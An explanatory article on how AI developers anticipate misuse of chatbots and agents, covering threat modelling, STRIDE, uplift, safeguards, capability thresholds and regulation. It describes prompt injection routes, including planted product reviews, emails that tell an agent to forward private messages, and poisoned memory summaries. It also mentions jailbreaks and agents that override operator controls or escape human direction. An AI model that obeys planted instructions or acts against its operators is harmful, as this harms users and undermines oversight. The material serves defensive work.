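# How AI Developers Anticipate Misuse: Threat Models for Chatbots and Agents

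## What misuse and threat modelling mean for chatbots and agents

Misuse of an AI product is its deliberate use to cause harm, either by its user or by someone else who has gained influence over it. For example, a fraudster might get a chatbot to draft scam letters, or a stranger might plant text on a web page to steer somebody else's AI assistant. AI developers try to anticipate such uses before release and keep revising their expectations afterwards. Their main method, threat modelling, comes from computer security. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a process for finding an AI system's vulnerabilities and anticipating how the system could cause harm, through misuse or otherwise.

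Practitioners often reduce threat modelling to the four questions in *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good enough job. The resulting threat model is a structured account of what needs protecting, who might attack it, by what routes, and which defences the team assumes will hold.

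### The parts of a threat model

Suppose an online shop puts a chatbot on its website to answer questions about deliveries and returns. Before each answer, the shop's software gives the model standing instructions, the customer's order record, the returns policy and the public reviews of the product. The chatbot can only answer questions, so it cannot change an order or pay out money.

The shop's assets are the things it wants to protect, such as customers' addresses and order histories. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to identify assets before considering attacks, and to include abstract assets such as users' safety and their trust in what the system tells them. Microsoft says teams often under-protect these abstract assets, even though failures there do the most lasting damage. For the shop, one such asset is customers' confidence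 that the chatbot describes the returns policy correctly.

Adversaries are the people who might want to damage or exploit those assets. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from a group within the web's main standards body, stresses their goals and motives, because a model of an attack depends on what the attacker wants. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, sorts the goals of attacks on generative AI into four groups, all of which apply to the shop. An attacker may want to put the chatbot out of service, make it give answers of the attacker's choosing, extract private information, or get around the owner's restrictions, for instance to make the chatbot write abusive messages. NIST calls this last goal "misuse enablement".

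How an adversary can attack depends on what they can reach. Any visitor can type into the shop's chat window, and anyone with an account can post a review that the model will read. A few attackers might be able to tamper with the model or its training data, but a shop that rents its model from a large developer has little control over either and has to rely on the developer to protect them.

A trust boundary is a line between parts of a system that deserve different levels of trust. A threat-modelling guide from Tufts University advises that data crossing such a line may need to be checked or blocked. The shop has one boundary between its own instructions and the customer's typing, and another between its own documents and the public reviews. Ordinary software can keep these sources apart fairly well, but a language model receives them all as one stretch of text. NIST traces many security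 weaknesses in language-model applications to this mixing of data and instructions in a single channel. A boundary drawn on the shop's diagram may therefore not be enforced inside the model.

Assumptions are the claims that the rest of the threat model depends on. One example in the Tufts guide is that all logged-in users mean well. The shop might assume this, and also that reviews contain only opinions about products and that the model will follow its standing instructions. Writing assumptions down is useful mainly because people can then ask what happens if they are false.

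The shop must then respond to each threat on its list. W3C's guide gives four options: eliminate the threat, reduce it, transfer it to someone else, or accept it. The shop could stop showing reviews to the model, which would eliminate that route of attack but make answers less helpful. It could also filter the reviews, make a supplier responsible for filtering them, or accept the risk. The guide repeats a line from a security presentation, "Attackers simply ignore your threat model," and says the model needs revision whenever the product changes.

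### From chatbot to agent

A chatbot is a product in which a model answers in a conversation and a person decides what to do with the answer. An agent is one in which a model pursues a goal over several steps and acts through tools. In the post *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, Willison (2025), a software developer, shortens this to "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal".

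*A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop in which an agent works. The model receives an input, which may be a user's request or feedback from its surroundings, and produces an output. That output may be a tool call, a structured output that makes software do something, such as send an email or run code. The software carries out the call and returns the result to the model as new input. The cycle repeats, often many times, until the task is finished or the system stops to ask a person. A chatbot conversation is also a loop, but a person takes part in every turn.

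Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) illustrates the process with a business trip. A user asks an agent to file travel receipts. The agent reads each photo, extracts the amount and the vendor, assigns a category and submits the claim. If the expense system flags a hotel bill as over the nightly limit, the agent receives that message as a tool result and may ask whether to fetch the company's expense policy before it tries again. Anthropic divides such a system into the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools, and the environment in which the agent runs. The code, tools and instructions around a model are more commonly called a scaffold. A threat model that covers only the model is incomplete, because even a well-trained model is exploitable if its scaffold is poorly designed.

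*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, an essay on the website of the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, defines five levels of autonomy by the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work and calls on the agent for help. At higher levels, the user becomes a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for preferences, then an approver, and finally an observer. The essay treats the level as a design decision, separate from how capable the model is. It also separates autonomy from agency, the capacity to form and carry out an intention, which depends partly on the available tools. A program that can use only a calculator but runs all day without supervision has high autonomy and low agency. An agent that has many tools but checks in with its user before acting has high agency and low autonomy. In a threat model, the tools limit what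 an attacker could do with a hijacked agent, and the degree of supervision affects whether anyone would notice in time.

Users as well as developers affect how much autonomy an agent has. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without approving individual actions in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The same study examined 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems had made through Anthropic's programming interface. About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one protection, such as restricted permissions, 73% appeared to have a human involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible. These figures cover one company's traffic in late 2025 and early 2026, and a Claude model classified the tool calls with only a partial view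 of each customer's system. Still, they suggest that a lot of the software called "agents" at the time was closely supervised.

### Who turns the product against whom

People discussing AI harms often run together three situations that call for different defences.

In one kind of misuse, a user uses the product to harm other people. This sometimes takes no technical skill, because the harmful request looks like an innocent one. For example, a request for a persuasive email to a bank's customers could be for marketing or fraud. If the product would refuse a request, the user may try a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what its developer trained or instructed it to refuse. NIST classifies jailbreaks as direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user. The victims are usually outside the conversation, and the developer may never hear from them.

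In another case, an outsider turns the product against its user. The outsider typically uses indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in content that a model reads, such as a web page or an email. The model then follows them as if its user had given them. The outsider only needs to control something that the product will read, so a review on the shop's website is a route of attack. An agent sorting an inbox might read an email with hidden instructions to forward private messages to a stranger. NIST notes that the user is often the one harmed.

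The two techniques overlap. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) defines jailbreaking by its result, a breach of safety policy, and prompt injection by its mechanism, the treatment of an attacker's content as instructions. An injected instruction can therefore also be an attempt at a jailbreak. For threat modelling, though, the more important difference is whom the developer trusts. *What Guides the Agent?* (2026), a paper on unauthorised agent behaviour, makes its trust assumptions explicit. It writes the agent's action as

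y = F(q, C)

where q is the user's request and C is the outside material that the agent has taken in, such as documents and tool results. The paper assumes that q is trustworthy and C is not, and calls the agent "honest but vulnerable", meaning that it does not set out to violate the user's goals but may mistake planted text for a command. That is a sensible model of injection. It is no use at all against a fraudster, because there the danger lies in q. A product open to the public needs both models at once, and a defence that works under one may do nothing under the other.

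In the remaining situation, the product causes harm without an attacker. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) calls such cases accidents and distinguishes them from misuse, in which a person intends harm, and from misalignment, in which an AI system knowingly acts against its developer's intent. For example, an agent can misread a request and delete the wrong files, or a customer can mistake a wrong answer for expert advice. Microsoft uses the term "accidental misuse" when people rely too heavily on a system or use it for something it was not designed to do, but these people mean no harm, so this is not misuse as defined above.

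Threat modelling for misuse focuses on malicious users and outsiders. Accidents matter when they expose a gap. If a customer mistypes an order number and the shop's chatbot shows them another customer's address, nobody has attacked the system. But the developers evidently assumed in their threat model that a check limited whose records the chatbot could access. That check was missing, and a thief could exploit the same gap on purpose.

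### Uplift, safeguards and testing

A harmful answer is not equally serious in every case, since some of what a chatbot can explain is already in any library. Uplift is how much more harm someone can do with an AI system than with the means they would otherwise have. To measure it, researchers give one group access to a model and compare its performance on a task with that of a group without access, which might have only the internet. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes a simple ratio:

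U = HAI / H

U = HAI / H, where HAI is the performance of people working with the AI and H is the performance of people working alone. A value of 1 means the AI added nothing. If people complete 10% of a task alone and 50% with help, U is 5. The paper also gives a stricter measure, S = HAI / max(H, AI), which compares the pair with the better of its two members. If the AI alone would have completed 40%, S is only 1.25, and most of the danger comes from the AI's own ability. U is limited as a guide to danger because it is also 5 when performance rises from 1% to 5%, which may still leave an attacker far from success.

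*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main label because the word implies an improvement that the evidence does not always show, and because different research communities attach different questions to it. This vagueness matters in practice when a company ties its decisions to the term. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one framework that sets thresholds at "material uplift" towards weapons or cyberattacks, and found no statement of how much uplift counts as material.

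A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse. Examples include training a model to refuse, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs or outputs), limits on an agent's permissions, and bans on abusive accounts. Developers usually combine several, a strategy known as defence in depth, expecting one layer to catch what another misses. This requires the layers to fail independently, and NIST warns that a detection system may share failures with the model it monitors. NIST and Microsoft therefore recommend designs that assume the model will fail and restrict the damage. If the shop later allowed its chatbot to pay refunds, a cap set in the payment software would still hold after an attacker had manipulated the model.

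Developers test safeguards through red teaming, in which people or programs attack the system as an adversary would. The results often include an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve a stated goal in a given test. A low rate can be misleading because attackers can try many times. If each attempt succeeds 1% of the time, independently of the others, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has about a 63% chance of at least one success. According to NIST, evaluations may also understate what someone with more time, money or luck could find. Developers often publish their results in a system card, a document that accompanies a model or product and describes its safety tests and safeguards.

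### How a threat model fails

Misuse may succeed because nobody foresaw the threat. General-purpose products are especially exposed because they have so many uses, and Bengio and colleagues observe that developers typically cannot anticipate and test every one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists among its unsolved questions how to account for unknown risks, which existing techniques capture poorly. The shop would be in this position if nobody there had realised that a product review could contain instructions.

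Developers can also fail by foreseeing a threat but ranking it low or accepting it. The shop might have discussed malicious reviews and decided that no one would bother. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from earlier technological disasters to AI, argues that organisations often underestimate risk systematically, and that trusting a manufacturer's claim that failure is unlikely creates a false sense of control. It cites the Therac-25, a radiation machine that caused several deaths and injuries in the 1980s. Overconfidence in the machine's design led people to discount incidents as they occurred. But accepting a risk is not always a mistake. Microsoft regards some leftover risk as an expected property of AI systems, and if harm follows, a developer who accepted a small risk for good reasons may have been unlucky.

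The shop may also have foreseen the threat and taken it seriously, but defended against it poorly. In this case, it did install a filter for reviews, but the filter worked only in English.

All these failures can produce the same leaked address, so the incident alone seldom reveals which one occurred. What the developer wrote beforehand is better evidence. A system card that names the threat shows that the developer had thought of it, and test results from before release may show whether the developer knew the defence was weak. A threat's absence from the public documents is harder to interpret, because companies need not publish their threat models and the threat may have been on an internal list. The right repair depends on which failure occurred. A better filter would help a shop that had a bad one, but a shop that never thought of reviews as a route of attack has to check what else the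 model reads.

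## How developers list possible misuse before release

Few AI developers publish their internal lists of threats, but their other documents show where the entries come from. A company can start with the prohibitions in its usage policy, bring in outside experts to probe them, work through security checklists, test its models for dangerous capabilities, and add misuse it has already seen on its platform.

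### Usage policies

A usage policy is a legal document that sets out what customers may not do with a product. It is often also the longest public list of the harms that a company has thought of. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has fifteen sections of prohibitions that apply to every user, on subjects from critical infrastructure and weapons to fraud and sexually explicit content. Some entries are very specific. The rules on deceptive campaigns, for example, forbid customers to publish websites that pose as independent sources to influence the answers of search engines and AI systems.

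Such a policy is only a starting point for a threat model, because its entries name acts but mostly leave out who would commit them and how. It also mixes dangers to the public with dangers to the company. One section, for example, covers jailbreaks and ban evasion alongside stolen payment methods and the unauthorised use of Claude's outputs to train other models. Many entries also depend on permission. Anthropic forbids people to look for vulnerabilities in a system without its owner's authorisation but allows it with authorisation, and the model usually has no way to check whether the user has it. Anthropic partly addresses this through a verification programme in which security professionals can apply for adjusted safeguards.

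For agents, Anthropic's *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* gives examples of misuse under four headings: surveillance, harmful content, scaled abuse and unauthorised access. Many are familiar offences that an agent could commit in bulk, such as spamming crisis helplines or filing mass complaints against someone through a website's abuse forms. Anthropic calls the examples non-exhaustive and makes users responsible for what their agents do. Customers who connect Claude to equipment that could injure people must also consider what might go wrong, including through prompt injection. These customers therefore do part of the threat modelling themselves, though they probably know the model less well than Anthropic does, even if they know the equipment better.

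### Outside experts

The people who write a usage policy may not know how extremist recruiters talk or how abusers approach children. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes Policy Vulnerability Testing, a method for filling such gaps. Anthropic works with specialists in terrorism, radicalisation, child safety and mental health to identify areas of concern, then gives the model challenging prompts on those subjects and checks the answers against the policy. The results influence the policy, the model's training and the systems that detect abuse.

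In Anthropic's published example, the company worked with the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, before the 2024 US election to find out when Claude might give outdated information. It then added a banner that directed users with election questions to authoritative sources. This example concerns accidental harm, so it provides little evidence of how often experts uncover a malicious use that the company had missed. Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* describes the tests as covering topics already in the policy, which suggests that the experts mainly add detail to existing entries. They could still add new ones, because Anthropic consults them on what to worry about before it runs the tests.

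Anthropic's staff also use a "Unified Harm Framework", which sorts possible harms into five categories: physical, psychological, economic, societal and individual autonomy. They use it to prompt discussion, not as a grading system. When they list possible harms, it is probably most useful for drawing attention to ones that a security engineer might not think of, such as a product manipulating lonely people.

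### Security checklists

A usage policy starts from harms. Security teams more often start from the parts of a product and work out how each could fail.

Microsoft's 2026 guidance adapts this approach to AI applications. Microsoft says the older methods need changing because the same input can produce different outputs, models tend to follow whatever instructions they receive, and tools and memory let one failure spread into others. It advises teams to study how the system really operates, which may differ from the design documents. This includes which outside sources the system reads, which tools it can use, where a person has to approve an action, and how the software enforces that requirement.

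The guidance calls prompt assembly a "first-class security boundary". Prompt assembly is the step in which software combines the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, saved memories, retrieved documents and tool results into the text that the model will read. During this step, untrusted text can come to look trustworthy without anyone deciding to trust it. Suppose the online shop's software summarises its product reviews every night and saves the summaries with the shop's own product notes. A malicious instruction in a review might survive into the summary, and the next morning the model would receive it as the shop's own material. A team whose diagram showed only a customer, a model and an arrow between them would miss this. Microsoft therefore recommends treating every point where outside data can influence prompts, memory or actions as high-risk by default. It adds that many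 teams find AI systems more likely to fail in the gaps between components than at their obvious boundaries. Microsoft gives no figures for this, but the review example shows how it could happen.

Microsoft reduces the work to three tasks for teams just starting out: map where untrusted data enters, decide what the system must never do, and design ways to detect and respond to failures at scale.

Developers can also draw on two older resources, STRIDE and MITRE ATLAS. STRIDE is a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised at Microsoft in 1999, named after the initials of six classes of security threat. A team draws a diagram of its system and considers all six classes for each component and each flow of data. MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation. It groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each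 stage, from reconnaissance to the final damage, and includes case studies of real attacks and of researchers' demonstrations. A team can use it to compare its own system with others that people have already attacked.

### A STRIDE pass over a coding assistant

Consider an assistant that can read a software project's files and public bug reports, edit the code, run commands, and submit changes through a developer's account. A short STRIDE analysis of this assistant might produce these entries.

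| Class | What the attacker does | Possible entry for the coding assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spoofing | Poses as someone else | A stranger's bug report passes for an instruction from the project's owner |
| Tampering | Alters data or code | Someone changes a settings file that the assistant reads at the start of every session |
| Repudiation | Acts in a way that nobody can later prove | The assistant submits work under the developer's name, so the records don't show which of them made a change |
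| Information disclosure | Exposes secrets | Passwords in the project's files end up in the model's input, and from there in a public change |
| Denial of service | Makes the service unavailable | Hostile files keep the assistant busy until it exhausts its budget |
| Elevation of privilege | Gains rights they should not have | Someone who may only post bug reports causes the assistant to run commands with the developer's rights |

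The exercise is worth the hour it takes because most of the entries point to a fix, such as giving the assistant its own account, preventing it from accessing passwords, capping its spending, or requiring approval for certain commands. Some attacks appear in more than one row. For example, a planted bug report starts as spoofing and becomes elevation of privilege if it works. This overlap is harmless because the purpose is to notice each attack at least once.

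But suppose the developer is a criminal who asks the assistant to build a convincing copy of a bank's login page. The developer has logged in honestly and altered nothing that belongs to anyone else. The logs are complete, no secret has leaked, the service is running normally, and the assistant has used only its intended permissions. The victims are the bank's customers, who do not appear on the diagram. None of the six classes applies, because each describes the loss of something the system's owner wants to preserve, and the owner has lost nothing.

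ATLAS mostly shares this limitation because it concentrates on attacks against the AI system itself. To find the fake login page, the team has to consider what a legitimate user could do to other people with each of the assistant's permitted functions. Microsoft's guidance includes a version of this step, in which teams ask how the system could help an adversary, intentionally or not. The usage policy also helps, since Anthropic's explicitly forbids phishing sites that imitate legitimate pages.

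Recognising the threat does not make it easy to stop. Web developers copy the look of login pages for honest reasons, including training a bank's staff to spot fraud. The list entry would have to include what distinguishes a criminal from an honest developer, and that might be visible only in the account's other activity.

Some checklists are also written specifically for agents. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, organises security practices by layer: the model, the guardrails and architecture, the harness and the tools. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly wrote guidance on agentic AI. Their advice includes considering whether a repetitive task needs an agent, since other solutions may carry less risk. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes lists of risks for language-model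 applications and agents.

### Tests of dangerous capabilities

A listed threat matters more if the model would give an attacker substantial uplift, so developers test what it can do.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company connects its list of possible misuse to its tests. OpenAI develops risk scenarios and threat models using its own research and advice from outside experts, industry bodies and governments. It then tests the model for the specific threats in those scenarios and places it in a capability tier. The framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control is mainly about a model that escapes human direction, while the other categories are mainly about people who use the model to do harm.

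OpenAI's pre-deployment tests measure proxies for these dangers, so a reassuring result can be wrong. OpenAI treats any single measurement as a lower bound on what the model can do, because a better scaffold may get more out of the same model later. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule that out. These precautions are sensible but only help with threats that somebody has built a test for.

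OpenAI acknowledges that its tests have limited reach in two areas. It cannot fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also regards its approach to harmful manipulation as exploratory, and believes that monitoring after release may work better there than evaluations beforehand. This second limit is a large one because harmful manipulation includes influence operations, a well-known kind of misuse. OpenAI therefore expects to learn most of what it needs to know about them after the model is released.

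Testing a new function, and not just a new model, can also add a threat to the list. When Anthropic evaluated its computer use tool, it found that the tool could increase the production and distribution of spam. A chatbot can write spam, but a tool that operates a computer can also send it. Before launch, Anthropic responded with new detection methods and the option to disable the tool for suspicious accounts. It also added protections for users against prompt injection.

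### Misuse already seen on the platform

A company that has released several models can add the abuse it saw with earlier ones to its list for the next. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* (2025) added a section on attacks against computers, networks and infrastructure. Anthropic explained that agentic tools had created new risks, including malware creation and cyberattacks, and cited cases from its March 2025 threat intelligence report.

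The following year's revision, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), drew on misuse in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Anthropic had caught state-run media, official propaganda bodies and private companies using Claude to operate fake accounts and invented news sites. Its rules already prohibited this but were scattered across the sections on elections, fraud, privacy and disinformation. The update, in effect since 12 November 2026, brought them together and extended them explicitly to commercial as well as political deception. Anthropic had foreseen the threat in general terms, and experience mostly helped it describe how organisers actually ran these operations.

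Threat reports also describe the attackers, whom usage policies leave out. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers cyber operations by suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals. A team can use such cases to replace the vague "malicious user" in a threat model with an attacker whose aims and resources are known.

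### The legal duty to look ahead

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of this work compulsory. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to evaluate the risks that may arise from both intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Article 3 defines such misuse as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems, including other AI systems.

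The definition does not mention intent, so it covers an employer who carelessly applies a hiring tool to the wrong kind of job, even though a security team would not call that employer an attacker. The duty applies only to high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment or credit scoring, which usually excludes general chatbots and coding assistants. The original 2024 text applied the duties to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. That date is now unreliable, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties to as late as December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

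Since 2 August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that stem from the models' capabilities. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to show compliance. Its signatories commit to following a structured process for identifying systemic risks and to writing scenarios for how each could occur. They must consider a wide range of possible harms, including four mandatory categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

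OpenAI's framework uses exactly those four categories. They match because OpenAI (2026) published the framework in May to explain how its practices fit the Code and California's law. OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a category in its own Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the framework it wrote for regulators includes the related risk of harmful manipulation, perhaps because of the Code.

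California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks. The law defines these as foreseeable and material risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Only certain kinds of incident count, including those involving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight, so a gang that directed a model through each stage of an attack would apparently fall outside that clause. OpenAI's cyber category is broader and includes help that lowers the barriers for malicious actors.

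Neither the Code nor the California law requires developers to do much to anticipate ordinary scams or harassment, because individual cases fall far below their thresholds. Companies largely choose which of these misuses to list.

### Guidance on attackers and on malfunction

Official guidance on AI agents does not always concern misuse, even when headlines suggest it does. In a TechRadar opinion piece of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises a NIST playbook for leaving victims exposed. The playbook is almost certainly *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October. Townsend's (2026) article on the document's ten voluntary practices, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*, also uses "rogue" in its headline.

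The document addresses malfunctions rather than attacks. It covers "control incidents", in which an agent compromises its operator's policies or security measures through significant "uninstructed" actions, meaning actions that neither the operator nor an adversary directed. In a footnote, the agencies give prompt injection and deliberately backdoored models as examples of what they do not treat as the primary cause of such an incident. The document is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though the agencies think some of the practices may also suit companies that deploy them.

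Many of the recommended controls would also limit an attacker, because they restrict a hijacked agent as well as a malfunctioning one. NIST, NSA and CISA advise giving agents only the access they need, restricting their network connections to an approved list, and building ways to stop them quickly. But the document doesn't describe who might attack or why, so a team that used it as its misuse checklist would miss the criminal with the fake login page.

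NIST separately asked for public comments on the security of AI agents, covering both threats and uncompromised models that cause damage by pursuing the wrong objective. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common position among respondents, including Amazon and Microsoft, was that NIST should extend its existing frameworks instead of creating new ones for agents.

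### Do lists only reproduce known threats?

Extending existing frameworks saves effort, but critics can object that developers' lists mostly contain threats somebody has already recognised. A good deal of evidence supports this objection. ATLAS records past attacks and demonstrations, Anthropic's experts test topics from its existing policy, and the categories in OpenAI's framework match a list that European officials published. The companies do not really deny the problem. Microsoft concedes at the start of its guidance that nobody can anticipate every misuse, and Anthropic says in its policy that it will make updates when it learns of "unanticipated risks".

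Much misuse is not new, which weakens the objection to listing. Fraud, harassment and propaganda are all older than chatbots, and a company that overlooked them would have no excuse. The objection is stronger when a product gains a new function, because the old list may not include the misuse that function makes possible.

Developers reply that monitoring and open-ended testing can find misuse that the lists omit. Some monitoring depends on the list, however. Each of Anthropic's classifiers is designed to detect a particular type of harm, so it is poorly suited to finding a type that nobody has named. But Anthropic also groups conversations by topic to see how people are using Claude. In addition, it summarises an account's interactions and examines the summaries together, which can reveal an automated influence operation in which each request looks harmless. Its investigators also follow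 hacker forums and social media, where they may learn of a method before they recognise it in their own traffic.

These methods can find kinds of misuse that no one had listed, but monitoring finds them only after someone starts trying them. That delay may be tolerable for spam, because the company can ban the accounts and improve its filters. It is much harder to accept for a biological weapon, which is why developers focus so much of their pre-release testing on a few extreme dangers.

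Before release, developers can use open-ended testing, in which testers explore a product without a fixed list of harms. Anthropic's discovery about spam and computer use shows that pre-release evaluation can find a threat in time to act on it, but this is a single success that the company chose to publish. Judging how well the method works would also require knowing which threats the testers missed, and developers rarely publish their internal lists in a form that outsiders could compare with what happened later.

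## How developers rank the threats they have listed

After listing threats, a developer has to decide which to work on first and which are serious enough to delay a release. Scoring formulas help with setting the order of work. To decide which threats should delay a release, the largest developers use capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

### Multiplying and adding

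The classic formula in computer security is

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

The formula calculates risk by multiplying threat (the attacker's intent and ability), vulnerability (the weakness they could exploit), and impact (the damage if they succeed), so the risk is zero if any of the three is zero. This is reasonable for predicting attacks, because if nobody wants to attack an online shop's chatbot, it doesn't matter how weak its defences are.

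Anthropic scores suspicious accounts with its AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES), described in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026). The score adds three signals: the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution to the harm the actor asked for, and the observed or potential impact. The total runs from 0 to 100, and Anthropic uses it to sort both accounts and attack techniques into low, medium, high and critical tiers.

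Anthropic chose addition so that the score would still be meaningful when one signal was missing or unclear. Guru and colleagues give two scenarios in which multiplication would hide a problem. In one, an inexperienced user accidentally produces a working exploit that could spread by itself while experimenting with a coding agent. The user had no bad intent, so the product is zero, even though the model provided a lot of uplift. In the other, an openly malicious user develops working malware with Claude, but Anthropic has no evidence that anyone has deployed it. The impact is zero because there is no known victim, so the product is also zero, even though this is when Anthropic would most like to step in.

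Suppose analysts score two cases from 0 to 1 on each signal and weight the signals equally, which may not be what Anthropic does. Case A is the accidental exploit. In Case B, a minor criminal got some help with a modest attack.

| Case | Threat | Contribution | Impact | Product | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.40 |

Multiplying the scores ranks B first because only B has everything a deliberate attack requires, while averaging them ranks A first because the model gave much more dangerous help in A. Multiplying is better for judging which case is more likely to end in an attack, and averaging is better for judging which case most deserves a closer look.

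The disagreement depends on scoring A's intent as exactly zero, though. If the analysts were unsure about A's intent and scored it 0.1, A's product would be 0.072, and A would come first under both methods. So part of Anthropic's problem would disappear if analysts who multiply stopped entering zero when they mean "unknown".

Adding also has a weakness. Suppose a third user announces that he wants to bring down a bank (0.9) but could at most annoy a few people (0.3). The model gives him no useful help (0), yet his mean is 0.40, the same as B's. Guru and colleagues accept this kind of trade-off, and say ARiES measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

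They also checked how much the ranking depends on the actor's technical skill. When they removed skill from the score, the six highest-scoring accounts stayed in the same order, and the old and new rankings of all 832 banned accounts in the study had a correlation of 0.96. The ranking is therefore not very sensitive to the judgement of skill. It is harder to establish whether the ranking is right, because that would require comparing the scores with the harm that the accounts went on to cause.

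When analysts apply them to one account at a time, both methods also leave out how common a threat is. A thousand petty fraudsters would each get a low score, and neither method would add up the scores.

### Capability thresholds

Before release, a model has no users whose behavior developers can assess, so they rank threats by what the model would make possible. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets five tests for which dangers to track most closely. The harm must have a plausible route, the relevant capability must be measurable, and the outcome must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The outcome must also be "net new", meaning the same people could not have achieved it at the same scale or cost with the tools of 2021. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy.

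Each tracked area has two thresholds: High, for models that significantly increase an existing danger, and Critical, for models that create a new kind of danger. In biology, for example, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic relevant training meaningful help in making a known threat. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one, or if it could complete the whole process through connected equipment without human intervention.

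Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, also use thresholds, but the companies differ on which harms have a threshold and what they do when a model reaches one.

| Company | Thresholds for misuse | Other thresholds | What follows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons; cyberattacks | AI that improves itself | At High, sufficient safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too |
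| Anthropic | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones | Sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Protections that the company plans for itself, and stricter ones that it recommends to the whole industry |
| Google | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation | AI research; misalignment | A review of the remaining risk before external release |

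The threshold for misuse is usually an amount of uplift, so it depends on what the developer compares the model with. For novices, OpenAI compares it with the tools of 2021. Google compares it with a world without generative AI, and for new weapons Anthropic compares it with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline is important because if developers compared each model only with the previous one, a series of small improvements could produce a very dangerous model without any single release appearing to add much.

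The response to a threshold is less fixed, because it can depend on competitors. OpenAI says it may relax its requirements if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided that this does not meaningfully increase the overall risk and that OpenAI remains more protective than the other developer. Google also considers what other public models can do when judging how much risk a release would add. This makes sense for a single company, since withholding a model achieves little if criminals can get the same help elsewhere. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one has a lot of influence over everyone's standards.

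Anthropic responded to the same problem in February 2026 by rewriting its policy. The previous version committed it to reducing its own models' risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The new one separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing alone. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, cautiously supports the change. GovAI thinks honesty about constraints is better than commitments a company won't follow, but that the overall effect will depend on how Anthropic implements the change and how other companies react.

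Google runs "early warning evaluations" and sets alert thresholds below each critical level, to flag when a model might reach that level before its next full assessment. In April 2026 it added "tracked" levels for harms that would be significant but not severe. Among the misuse risks, only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats have a tracked level so far.

### The severity cut-off in OpenAI's newer framework

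OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework sets a much lower threshold for severity than its Preparedness Framework, close to the one in California's law. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion in losses, in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is hundreds of times higher.

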